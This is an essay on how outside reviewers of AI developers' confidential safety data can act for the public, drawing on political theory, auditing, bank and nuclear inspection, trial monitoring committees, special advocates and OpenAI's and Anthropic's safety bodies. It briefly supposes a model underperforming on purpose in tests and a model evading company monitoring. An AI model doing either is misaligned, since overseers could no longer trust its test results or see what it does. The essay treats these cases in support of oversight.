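# How outside reviewers of AI developers' confidential safety data can represent the public

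## Why a few reviewers see safety data the public cannot

AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, hold most of the evidence about how safe those models are. Their staff run tests, write up incidents and argue in internal documents over which risks to accept. Developers publish some of this evidence in the reports that accompany new models, but much of it stays confidential. A developer's confidential safety data is the non-public information that bears on risk, including unreleased models, training records, incident logs, internal risk analyses, and things employees know but never wrote down.

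A few outsiders see part of an AI developer's confidential safety data. They include auditors, government testers, nonprofit evaluators (organisations that test models or assess a developer's safety practices) and, since late 2026, evaluators whose staff work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Broadly, an outside reviewer is anyone who examines such data without being on the developer's staff. Everyone else receives a conclusion, sometimes with passages missing, and has to decide how far to trust it. In effect, the reviewer examines the data on the public's behalf, and political theorists have long debated what acting on someone's behalf involves.

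### What developers hold back, and why

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists what a reviewer would need beyond the public product. This includes incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes, logs of decisions, and accounts of how the company used its computing power, which could reveal an unannounced training run. Interviews with staff fill gaps in these records. A reviewer may also need the model's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) or a version of the model without its safety guardrails. With the unguarded version, a tester can find out whether the model knows how to culture a pathogen, a question it would refuse to answer if a member of the public asked.

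The most obvious reason developers keep this material confidential is to protect trade secrets. Training methods and internal tools are valuable to rivals, and Brundage and colleagues note a concern that an auditor who works for several developers might carry information from one to another. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), part of a US Commerce Department report on AI accountability, warns that outside access can endanger both a developer's trade secrets and its controls against misuse. Model weights are the most sensitive material, because anyone who copies them has the model.

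Safety data can also include other people's private information. Conversation logs contain whatever customers typed, and privacy law limits access to some datasets. NTIA gives the example of a test for discriminatory lending, which might require personal data about loan applicants. Export controls can stop foreign nationals from seeing certain technical information. Legal privilege keeps a client's communications with its lawyers out of court. A company that shows an outsider its lawyers' analysis of an incident may lose that protection, so its lawyers have reason to withhold the analysis even from a reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

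Publishing some findings would also help attackers. An account of how testers got past a model's safeguards, for example, shows others how to do the same. For this reason, developers already withhold details of their threat models (accounts of how someone might use a model to cause harm) for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Brundage and colleagues expect developers to withhold more information of this kind as criminals and states misuse AI systems.

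Legislators have accepted much of the case for confidentiality. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, lets developers of frontier models redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm ZwillGen. The state also collects reports of critical safety incidents. These reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), although the authorities may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

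A good general reason for secrecy does not show that any particular passage had to be withheld. The company that decides whether releasing a finding would do harm is usually also the company the finding would embarrass. In *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, a 2007 article about government secrets, Sagar compared the executive branch, which is in the same position, to a suspect who has to supply the evidence. In *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*, Chinen (2009) found the claim that intelligence agencies must protect their sources and methods compelling in some cases and weak in many others. He advised asking hard questions of those who invoke secrecy and heavily discounting the argument if their answers are poor. That seems right for AI developers too, but it requires someone who is in a position to ask the questions.

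Fuller publication would help, and Brundage and colleagues think developers could and should publish more than they do, but the public still could not verify the central safety claims. If a developer says its model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, a reader of the published results cannot tell exactly how the testers ran the evaluation, whether the result holds outside it, or whether the company softened or left out a worse one. The staff who wrote up the results may have been under pressure to meet a launch date. Testing the public product is not enough either, because a developer may use its riskiest systems only internally, or offer versions with fewer guardrails to selected customers. A capable model may even underperform on purpose during a test. Someone with the expertise to interpret the records behind the published results therefore has to examine them.

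Some of the people who reached this conclusion stand to benefit from it. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate models co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes that outsiders with deep access to non-public information verify developers' claims. This would bring such organisations more work. Readers still cannot check those claims themselves, but it is less clear whether private reviewers are the right people to do it. That depends on whom the reviewers can be said to act for.

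### Acting for people who cannot see the evidence

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, most modern discussion of representation starts from Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). Pitkin separated several ideas that people ordinarily confuse. Authorisation is the process that gives a representative the position, such as an election or an appointment. Accountability is whether the people represented can later demand an explanation and punish the representative for a bad one. Acting in people's interest is a separate idea, and it can happen without either. For example, if a developer hires an evaluator who finds a flaw in a safeguard, and the developer repairs it, the public is better off even though no member of the public chose the evaluator or could dismiss them.

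On Pitkin's fuller definition, representing people means acting in their interest "in a manner responsive to them". A representative need not follow people's wishes at every step, but those wishes must be able to influence what the representative does. A reviewer who benefits the public but is closed to what it wants falls short of this definition and is closer to a benefactor.

The best historical case for representatives whom nobody chose comes from Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century British politician. Birmingham elected no members of Parliament in his day, but Burke held that it had virtual representation because Bristol's members stood for the trading interest, which Birmingham shared. An evaluator could similarly argue that its staff share the public's interest in preventing an AI-assisted epidemic, since they would suffer from one along with everyone else. But Burke, as Pitkin reads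 him, thought that interests were few, fixed and objective, and that an elite was best placed to discover them. His argument works for the epidemic but much less well for deciding how much risk is worth accepting for how much benefit, because people differ on that question and a reviewer's own tolerance for risk is no substitute for theirs.

Burke also gave the classic statement of one side in the dispute over whether representatives should be trustees, who use their own judgment on behalf of others, or delegates, who carry out others' instructions. He took the trustee side, telling the voters of Bristol in 1774 that he owed them his judgment and would betray them if he sacrificed it to their opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates the delegate view most strongly with James Madison, who described representative government as a delegation to a small number of elected citizens.

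An outside reviewer can hardly act as a delegate on the evidence, since nobody can give instructions about a log they have never read. But a legislature could give instructions about the standard, setting in advance which risks reviewers must examine and how sure they have to be, and leave the reading of the logs to them. The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld (2009) allows for such mixtures by asking separately whose good a representative aims at, whose judgment the representative relies on, and how far sanctions affect what the representative does. Where no public body has set the standard, the reviewer has to supply it or take it from the developer's contract.

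People can also become representatives without being elected or systematically selected. Wendy Salkin (2024), as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls them informal representatives if an audience treats them as speaking or acting for a group. If legislators treat an evaluator's verdict as the public's own check on a company, the evaluator acquires that role, possibly without wanting it. Salkin insists that informal representatives gain influence this way, but not authorisation.

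Secrecy does its worst damage to accountability. The Blog of the APA (2026), the blog of the American Philosophical Association, points out that people cannot hold government officials to account without knowing what the officials are doing and why. Jane Mansbridge, a political scientist, distinguishes accountability as giving an account from accountability as punishment for wrongdoing, and secrecy weakens both. The public receives an account without the evidence behind it and has little basis for deciding whether punishment is due. Reviewers cannot always fix this by disclosing more because, as Dennis Thompson observed in a line that Chinen quotes, evaluating some policies defeats them. For example, publishing a working attack on a model lets everyone judge how serious it is, but also makes it more serious because more people can use it.

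Sagar analyzed this problem in governments. Citizens cannot see state secrets, so they hand oversight to legislators and judges who can. But these overseers depend on the executive for much of what they see. Most members of the US Senate's intelligence committee, for example, learned of the Bush administration's warrantless wiretapping from the news. Any member of an ordinary committee who spots wrongdoing can go public, whereas a committee that guards secrets cannot let individual members disclose them at will. The danger of abuse therefore moves from the officials to the overseers. Citizens lack the information to tell whether oversight is working well or being abused, so they cannot rationally trust the overseers.

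Sagar's argument is stronger for AI in one way, because a reviewer whom a company chooses has no mandate from the voters, whereas Sagar grants that legislators have at least an indirect one. It is weaker in another way, because Sagar worried most about partisan majorities that would either protect the executive or embarrass it, and evaluators do not sit in party blocs. Two evaluators with separate funding could look at the same records and disagree in public, if their contracts allow it.

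The public can still have some grounds for trusting a review of data it cannot see. Mansbridge describes a selection model, in which people focus on choosing someone who already has their own reasons to do what is wanted, and rely less on monitoring and punishing them afterwards. The person chosen is still expected to explain their decisions. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane (2005), writing about international organisations, list seven constraints on those who hold power: hierarchy, supervision, funding, law, markets, peers and public reputation. Several could constrain a reviewer while the evidence stays secret. For example, a funder can withdraw its money, and a second evaluator with the same access can dispute the first one's findings. None of this can reassure outsiders unless they know the terms on which the reviewer works, but those terms can usually be made public even when the data cannot.

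### Four duties and six questions

A reviewer may owe four duties. Reviewers owe the developer confidentiality, generally under contract. They owe care in their work, which means testing claims properly and stating what the evidence does not support. They owe loyalty to whoever appoints or pays them, which may be the developer, a foundation or a government. They may also owe a duty to the public, but it is often the vaguest of the four, and a private contract need not mention it.

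They can collide. Imagine an evaluator that reads an incident log and learns that a model got around the company's monitoring by a method that would still work. Care requires a report that explains the finding and how much rests on it. Confidentiality forbids describing the log. The company, which will decide whether to invite the evaluator back, would like a mild sentence. The public would want to know that the monitoring failed, though publishing the method would put that same public at risk. Good character helps in such a spot, but a good deal depends on terms that somebody settled before the evaluator opened the log. Six questions bring those terms out:

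1. Who chooses the reviewer? Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 comparison of nine auditing regimes in other industries, describe auditors whom the audited firm selects as inclined to leniency, because they want the firm to select them again. This is an idealised type from the auditing literature and not a measurement of AI evaluators, but the incentive is easy to recognise. Some developers have given the choice a second key. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to stand apart from the company's investors, approve its selection of external reviewers and request reviews itself.

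2. Who pays? Money and selection often come from the same hand, though they need not. Turning down a developer's fee leaves another dependence in place, since evaluators, as Brundage and colleagues observe, rely on companies' goodwill for access.

3. What does the reviewer see? A reviewer who reads ten documents that the developer picked out has learned something different from one who could search the files. "We found no evidence" may be true in both cases.

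4. Who can cut the text? A developer may have a right of approval, meaning a contractual power to stop publication altogether, or only a right to ask for the removal of specified passages. The answer can hide in the detail of a policy. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, an independent third party reviews the company's report on the risks from a "highly capable" model if the report is "significantly redacted". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic judges whether the redactions are significant.

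5. Who learns of a cut? Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, whose proposal Sagar discusses, would let governments keep the details of a policy secret as long as the existence of the secret is public. A reader who knows that a page is missing can at least ask why. Sagar's objection is that reasons for secrecy can themselves give something away, and that the keeper of the secret gets to decide how much, so the reasons tend to come out vague. A reviewer who has read the missing page, and may say whether it mattered, gets around part of that objection.

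6. What follows if the reviewer is wrong, or stays silent? For leaks the answer tends to be definite. The safeguards that Brundage and colleagues list include nondisclosure agreements, contractual liability and professional sanctions for mishandling sensitive information. A reviewer who says too little faces no such certainty, and without some other rule may pay no price at all until an accident brings the omission to light.

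## Earlier models: company auditors, bank examiners, trial monitoring committees and security-cleared advocates

Outsiders in other fields were reading confidential records on other people's behalf long before anyone proposed it for AI. Auditors examine company ledgers for investors, and bank examiners read loan files for depositors. Trial monitoring committees track how all the patients in a drug trial are faring, which the patients themselves do not know. Security-cleared advocates read the secret intelligence behind the British government's accusations for people who may never see it themselves. Lawmakers, judges and doctors have revised the rules for these reviews several times, often after something went wrong.

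### Company auditors

Managers prepare their own company's accounts and have reason to make their performance look better than it is. US securities rules therefore require publicly traded companies to have an independent accountant examine the accounts and give an opinion on whether they fairly present the company's position. The company pays the accountant. *Accounting’s Big Lie*, a critique by the US watchdog group POGO, calls this arrangement a fundamental conflict of interest.

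The best-known statement of whom an auditor works for came out of a tax dispute. While auditing the oil company Amerada Hess, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) found $7,830 in questionable payments and opened a criminal investigation. It demanded the files of the company's auditor, Arthur Young, including papers that estimated how much extra tax the company might one day owe and so showed where its tax return was weakest. Amerada told the firm not to hand them over. An appeals court protected the papers because it feared that companies would stop being candid with auditors if the government could read the auditors' notes.

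In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected an analogy between auditors and lawyers. A lawyer is the client's loyal advocate, but an auditor who certifies public accounts takes on "a public responsibility transcending any employment relationship with the client". The justices called this a "public watchdog" function and said it required total independence.

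The justices also had a practical answer to the worry about candour. An auditor who believes that managers are holding something back cannot issue the normal, unqualified opinion and must instead qualify it, give an adverse one or decline to give one. Any of these warns investors of a possible problem, and the justices reasoned that responsible managers would not risk that to protect a doubtful tax position. The warning discloses no confidential documents, but it works only because investors know what a normal opinion looks like and notice when they do not get one. An AI evaluator who writes a different kind of report each time cannot give such a warning as easily.

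*Arthur Young* gave the tax authorities access to an auditor's papers, but it did not give investors a right to sue a careless auditor. Courts had been wary of such a right for decades. Cardozo (1931), in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, set out the classic reasons. In February 1924, a firm of accountants certified that a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Co., was worth about $1.07 million when it was insolvent. An employee of the importer had written $706,843 of invented sales beneath a junior accountant's total for money customers owed. The junior included them, thinking they could be verified later, but apparently they never were. A glance at the 17 invoices behind the figure would have raised suspicion, because they had no shipping numbers.

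The accountants had supplied 32 numbered copies of the certified balance sheet and knew that Stern would show them to lenders. Ultramares, a finance company, relied on one when it lent Stern money, which it lost when Stern went bankrupt. A jury awarded Ultramares $187,576. Cardozo, writing for New York's highest court, accepted that the evidence supported a finding of negligence but rejected the negligence claim. If accountants owed this duty to everyone who might read a certificate, he wrote, one blunder could make them liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The client could still sue for negligence because it had a contract with the accountants. Anyone who relied on the certificate could sue for fraud, which included claiming knowledge that the accountants did not have. The court ordered a new trial on the fraud claim.

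Cardozo distinguished an earlier case about a sale of beans, in which public weighers who certified the wrong weight had to compensate the buyer because the purpose of their work was to inform that particular buyer. Nearly sixty years later, in *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords drew a similar line for Britain. Caparo had bought shares in the company Fidelity and then taken it over. It said it had relied on a negligent audit. The judges held that an auditor is liable for this kind of loss only to a known recipient who relies on the statement for a specific purpose the auditor knows about. Parliament required audits so that shareholders could exercise their rights as a body in general meeting, not to help people decide whether to buy shares. Caparo therefore had no claim, even for the shares it bought after becoming a shareholder.

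The limit on auditors' liability can be defended because an audit fee is small compared with the losses of everyone who might read the accounts. A firm facing unlimited claims might also refuse risky clients or fill its opinions with disclaimers. But the limit means that the investors an auditor protects mostly cannot sue it for carelessness, while the company it audits can. The public is in a similar position with an AI evaluator, because it is very hard to know in advance who will be harmed by a model, or how many people. However, both cases concerned financial losses, and Cardozo noted that careless manufacturers could already be liable to strangers for bodily injury. Neither decision settles what a court would do if a careless safety review contributed to physical harm, so a legislature writing an AI audit law would do well to specify who may sue.

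Since 1995, US law has also required auditors to act if they find signs that a client has broken the law. The auditor must work out whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and, if so, tell management and make sure the board's audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly inconsequential. If the act has a material effect on the accounts, and the company's leaders fail to deal with it, the auditor must report to the full board if that failure is serious enough to affect the audit opinion or make the auditor resign. The company then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If no copy arrives, the auditor must send its report to the SEC within one more business day, even if it resigns.

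The law also bars private lawsuits over what such a report says, and the SEC can fine an auditor who wilfully fails to send one. This deals with the conflict between confidentiality and duty to the public, because the auditor does not have to decide alone whether to break a client's confidence. Yet the SEC's *Federal Register 30-Day Notice* puts the number of reports at fewer than ten a year. The low count could mean that the threat makes companies act before the deadline, or that auditors avoid reaching the conclusion that would start the reporting process. A similar rule for AI would also need a different trigger, since a developer can take a serious risk without breaking any law.

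After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress tried to reduce management's control over auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made a committee of the company's independent directors, rather than its chief executive, responsible for hiring the auditor, setting its fee and overseeing its work. The company still pays the fee. The partners who lead and review an audit must be replaced after five years, and the audit firm cannot also sell that client services such as bookkeeping or management work.

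The same Act created a regulator for auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It inspects firms with more than 100 publicly traded clients every year and other firms at least every three years. Its inspectors see confidential material about both the audit firm and the companies it audits. Under the U.S. Code, criticisms of a firm's quality-control system stay secret if the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of the inspection report. Otherwise they can become public.

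This gives firms a good reason to fix defects, but it also means that a firm with serious new defects every year, all corrected on time, looks the same from outside as a firm that never had any. The board has also withheld more than the law requires. PCAOB board member J. Robert Brown Jr. gave his own view of the practice in a 2020 speech, *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*. He explained that the statute bars the board only from publishing criticisms, but that since its early days the board had left out nearly all discussion of quality control because it feared a partial account would mislead. It also replaced the names of audited companies with letters, so a company's own audit committee might never learn that inspectors had found its audit deficient unless it asked and the firm chose to answer. Brown thought that publishing the names would do little harm and would push firms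 to improve. The board's early decisions seem to have lasted mainly because nobody outside had enough information to contest them.

### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Publishing a bank's loan files would expose its borrowers, and publishing a regulator's doubts about the bank could start a run on it. Governments therefore send their own staff to examine banks. These examiners, to whom Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators, have powers that no private reviewer can get by contract. US law lets federal examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Banks generally undergo a full on-site examination every 12 months, or every 18 months for many smaller banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has long kept resident teams at the largest ones.

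Bank examiners report to the bank and to their agency. The public does not see their ratings, and a bank may not publish its own. An examiner who reveals borrowers' names without authority can face criminal charges. Formal enforcement orders usually become public, so depositors learn that an agency has acted against a bank, but not how long examiners had been worried about it.

The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 gave outsiders a rare look at the confidential part of bank supervision. The Federal Reserve reported in its own review the next month that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Examiners had noticed much of what was wrong but, according to the review, had underestimated how vulnerable the bank was and had not pushed hard enough for fixes. Because the findings were secret, no depositor or journalist could ask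 why so many were still open.

The supervision of Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, showed the same weakness, along with financial dependence on the bank. A US Senate investigation reported in 2011 that examiners from the Office of Thrift Supervision had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank over about five years, while the agency took little forceful action. Although the agency was a public body, it lived on fees from the institutions it supervised, and Washington Mutual paid more than a tenth of the agency's revenue.

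Examiners who spend years inside one bank can also come to share its views, which economists call regulatory capture. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to study its supervision, and he described staff who deferred to the banks and hesitated to speak up. The usual remedies are to rotate examiners and limit the jobs they can take afterward. The OCC moves the lead examiners of large banks after about five years. In 2004, after the former lead examiner of Riggs Bank had gone to work there, Congress barred senior examiners, for one year after leaving their agency, from taking paid work with a bank they had supervised. The drawback of rotation is that new examiners need time to learn how a complicated institution works, and until then they know less than its staff.

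Nuclear inspectors work with much less secrecy than bank examiners. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing resident inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and now normally keeps at least two at each site, each for up to seven years. Under NRC regulations, plants must give them the same immediate access as regular employees, subject to security and radiation rules, and staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. This is close to the employee-level access that AI evaluators now seek, except that the plant cannot withdraw it. The NRC publishes most inspection reports and withholds mainly security matters, which suggests that inspectors can have permanent access to a dangerous facility without keeping their findings as secret as bank examiners do.

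Even so, inspectors with access to a site can miss serious problems. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, leaking boric acid ate through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Workers discovered the hole in March 2002, although the NRC had had inspectors at the site for years. An NRC task force faulted both the operator and the agency for failing to follow up earlier signs of the problem. The agency's inspector general separately found that concern about the operator's costs had heavily influenced the decision to let the plant run past the date by which NRC staff had wanted an inspection.

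### Trial monitoring committees and lay members

During a long clinical trial, somebody has to check whether the drug is killing people. But if the doctors or the company learn the interim results, they may treat patients differently, stop recruiting or change the plan to suit the numbers. So a few outsiders, called a data monitoring committee, see the results while everyone else stays "blind", meaning unaware of which patients received which treatment.

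The US Food and Drug Administration described the usual arrangement for trial monitoring committees in its 2006 guidance. The sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, normally appoints and pays the members. They include doctors who know the disease, at least one statistician and sometimes an ethicist, and none should have a serious financial or scientific stake in the outcome. A written charter, ideally agreed before anyone has seen results, sets out the committee's duties, meetings, statistical rules and procedures for handling conflicts of interest.

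Committee meetings have an open session and a closed one. The sponsor can attend the open session, which covers matters such as recruitment and data quality but doesn't compare treatments. In the closed session, the members see outcomes for each group, usually in a report from a statistician outside the sponsor's team. They then recommend that the trial continue, change or stop. The sponsor receives the recommendation without the figures behind it and makes the final decision. The minutes of the closed session stay with the committee until the trial ends.

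The committee therefore knows more than the company that pays it, at least about the most important question. An AI developer, by contrast, has normally seen everything it shows its reviewers. A developer could copy part of the design, for example by having outsiders run a decisive test and see the results first, but it could not blind itself to logs that its own staff produce.

Statistical rules keep the committee from reacting to luck. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference when the treatments are equally good. If they apply this test five times during a trial, the overall risk rises to about 14%, because each check is another opportunity for a chance difference to pass. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a widely used correction in 1979. It requires extremely strong evidence early in the trial and less as data accumulate, so that the overall risk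 stays at 5%.

Suppose that a trial plans to enrol 2,000 patients, half on a drug and half on a placebo, with five equally spaced looks at the deaths. The committee divides the difference in death rates by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would typically vary by chance. The result is called z, and these are the values it has to reach:

| Look | Patients with results | z needed to stop | Equivalent two-sided p-value |
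|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 800 | 3.23 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 2.63 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 2.04 | 0.041 |

At the second look, 60 of 400 placebo patients have died (15%), against 40 of 400 on the drug (10%). The overall death rate is 12.5%, so the standard error is √(0.125 × 0.875 × 2/400), or about 0.0234, and z is 0.05/0.0234, or 2.14. That would be significant in a single test, where the threshold is 1.96, but the threshold at this look is 3.23, so the trial continues. By the third look, 90 of 600 placebo patients have died (15%), against 57 of 600 on the drug (9.5%). The standard error is now 0.0189 and z is 2.91, above this look's threshold of 2.63, so the committee has grounds to recommend stopping the trial and offering everyone the drug.

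While the committee waited, some placebo patients died between the two looks who might have lived on the drug. But stopping early can overstate a drug's benefit. In a 2010 comparison of trials on the same questions, Dirk Bassler and colleagues found that trials stopped early for benefit reported considerably larger effects than trials that ran to the end. A committee can also depart from its rule, and it usually acts on weaker evidence if the drug appears to be doing harm. The rule helps accountability mainly because members wrote down in advance how much evidence would be enough. Anyone can later compare their decision with that standard, even though the data were secret at the time.

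A monitoring committee that can only make recommendations has little recourse if the sponsor misrepresents the results. In March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in a US trial. The trial's monitoring board told the company and federal health agencies that it was concerned about the use of outdated data. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, one of those agencies, made the concern public within about a day, and AstraZeneca soon issued an updated figure of 76%. This small revision was possible because the board could complain to a public body that was willing to publish its concern.

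Trial monitoring committees consist of experts and need not include a member of the public. By contrast, US regulations require research ethics boards (institutional review boards), which approve studies on human subjects before they start, to have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. One person can meet both requirements. The board normally cannot approve a study at a full meeting unless a non-scientist is present, although that person has no veto.

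Studies of these members suggest that they have little influence. In 2003, Sohini Sengupta and Bernard Lo reported that most of the members they interviewed valued the work, but some felt intimidated or poorly respected by the scientists. In 2012, Charles Lidz and colleagues reported that community members played a smaller part than other members in discussions at board meetings in medical research centres. The same year, Robert Klitzman published interviews with people involved in such boards, who disagreed about whom a community member was supposed to represent. One person cannot represent a whole city, and the regulations do not say how to choose community members or what they owe to anyone outside the board.

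Lay members can still be useful, especially in judging whether a consent form makes sense to someone who is not a doctor. In an AI review, they could help decide how much risk to accept for a given benefit. To influence that decision, though, they would probably need training, more than one seat, and the right to publish a dissent.

### Special advocates in closed hearings

British courts have gone furthest in giving an excluded person a representative who can see the secret evidence. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the United Kingdom in *Chahal*. The government had wanted to deport a man on national security grounds without showing the evidence to him or an independent court. Parliament responded in 1997 by creating the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, which can hear secret evidence while the person and their lawyers are out of the room. A security-cleared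 barrister, called a special advocate, stays to challenge the government's case.

A special advocate argues for the government to disclose more of its evidence, questions its witnesses and makes submissions on what stays secret. One of the government's law officers appoints the advocate, although the person they represent can usually express a preference among the available barristers. Under the 1997 Act, the advocate represents that person's interests but is not responsible to them. Special advocates are about as pure an example of a trustee as the law provides, and the person cannot dismiss them as they could their own lawyer.

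Before reading the secret material, the advocate can talk freely with the person. Afterwards, the advocate generally needs the tribunal's permission to discuss the case with them, and the government is notified of the request and can object. This is because even an innocent-sounding question might reveal a source. If an advocate asks where someone was on a particular Tuesday, the person learns that an informant or a listening device was there too. But the restriction can also keep the advocate from learning facts that only the person may know, such as that they spent that Tuesday in hospital.

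The arrangement has sometimes worked. In 2004 the Commission overturned the detention of a Libyan man known as M, whom the government had held without trial as a suspected terrorist, and the Court of Appeal let the decision stand. Lord Woolf, the senior judge, took the case as evidence that special advocates could secure justice for detainees. Later judges doubted that advocates could do so without the detainee's help. The European Court of Human Rights held in *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009) that an advocate could not be of real use unless the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give effective instructions. A few months later, in *AF (No 3)*, the House of Lords applied this ruling to control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects. The government had to disclose the substance of the allegations its case depended on, even if the sources remained secret.

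Britain's Supreme Court was more sceptical in *Al Rawi* (2011), a claim for damages by former Guantánamo detainees who accused the security services of complicity in their mistreatment. The majority refused to introduce secret hearings into ordinary civil cases without Parliament's approval. Lord Kerr warned that a judge who sees more evidence will not necessarily reach a better decision, because evidence "insulated from challenge may positively mislead". His point applies to any reviewer who reads only what one side has supplied. Parliament authorised such hearings two years later, in the Justice and Security Act 2013.

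Special advocates were among the strongest critics. Ian Macdonald, a leading immigration barrister, resigned in 2004 in protest at the indefinite detention that the hearings supported. When the government proposed to extend secret hearings in 2011, more than fifty special advocates signed a response calling them inherently unfair. They complained that they had little practical means of calling their own evidence, such as testimony from an independent expert, and that the government often disclosed material late. They could rarely overcome its objections to releasing more. They also seldom asked for permission to speak to the person whose interests they represented, partly because the request itself could reveal their planned argument to the government.

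After the advocate has read the secret material, the person's ordinary lawyers can still send written information and questions. The advocate may acknowledge receipt but needs permission to reply further. Outside researchers could send questions to an AI evaluator in the same way without risking a leak, but they would know what to ask only if the developer had published enough about its safety claims.

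## Committees inside the company: OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

OpenAI and Anthropic designed their own overseers, whereas Parliament decided what special advocates may see and do. Two state attorneys general later added to OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee consists of board members who can stop a model's release. The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot do that, but they choose some of the company's directors. Members of both bodies are outsiders in that they do not work for the company, though each company helped select them.

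### Whom the directors must consider

Both companies are public benefit corporations (PBCs), a type of for-profit company that Delaware introduced in 2013. Directors of a PBC have much more freedom than those of an ordinary company to put other people's interests ahead of shareholders' money, especially when someone offers to buy the company. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, a report on Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter. Its directors might have thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, but his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duties.

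Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and the public benefit named in its charter, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance and written by lawyers who helped design the trust. For Anthropic, that benefit is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

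Delaware law does not specify how much weight each of these interests gets. Suppose releasing a model would earn a billion dollars but carry a small risk of helping a terrorist. The directors could probably either release it or withhold it, as long as they informed themselves, had no personal stake in the decision and made one that a person of sound judgment could approve.

The statute tells directors to consider the people the company affects, but only shareholders can sue over the balance the directors strike. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Letting everyone affected sue would also raise Cardozo's worry about liability to an indeterminate class, since almost anyone could say that an AI company's conduct affects them. People the company injures can still sue over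 the injury, as they could with any other company.

A stock market listing would make it much easier for shareholders to bring this claim against Anthropic. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the company's filing for the share sale, gives an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. Two percent of that is $30 billion, but 2,000 people who each owned $1,000 of shares could together reach the $2 million threshold. They would still have to overcome a legal test that is lenient toward directors. Other shareholders could use the same right to complain that the directors had cared too much about humanity and too little about profit.

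### OpenAI's committee and the attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later moved its commercial work into a company the nonprofit controlled. The nonprofit's board set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Its first members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, who therefore helped oversee his own decisions. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. In a resolution of 15 September 2024, the board gave the committee the job of "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of OpenAI and the companies it controls. Two years later, critics were still asking OpenAI to publish the whole resolution.

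In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) with conventional shares. The nonprofit held charitable assets, so the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could have sued to stop the change. In October 2025 they agreed not to object to a revised plan, in return for about twenty commitments. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and a stake of about 26%, which Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) valued at $130 billion.

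Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the board of OpenAI's nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The safety committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract with the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee has four members, according to *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who opposed the original restructuring plan.

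The memorandum also replaces the usual PBC balancing duty on safety and security questions. The company's directors must consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests. This rule is stricter than Delaware's, but it does not require directors to choose the most cautious option. A director could sincerely believe that releasing a model sooner would help humanity by speeding up medical research or keeping a less careful rival from getting ahead. An outsider would find it hard to show that a director who claimed to believe this was really thinking about revenue.

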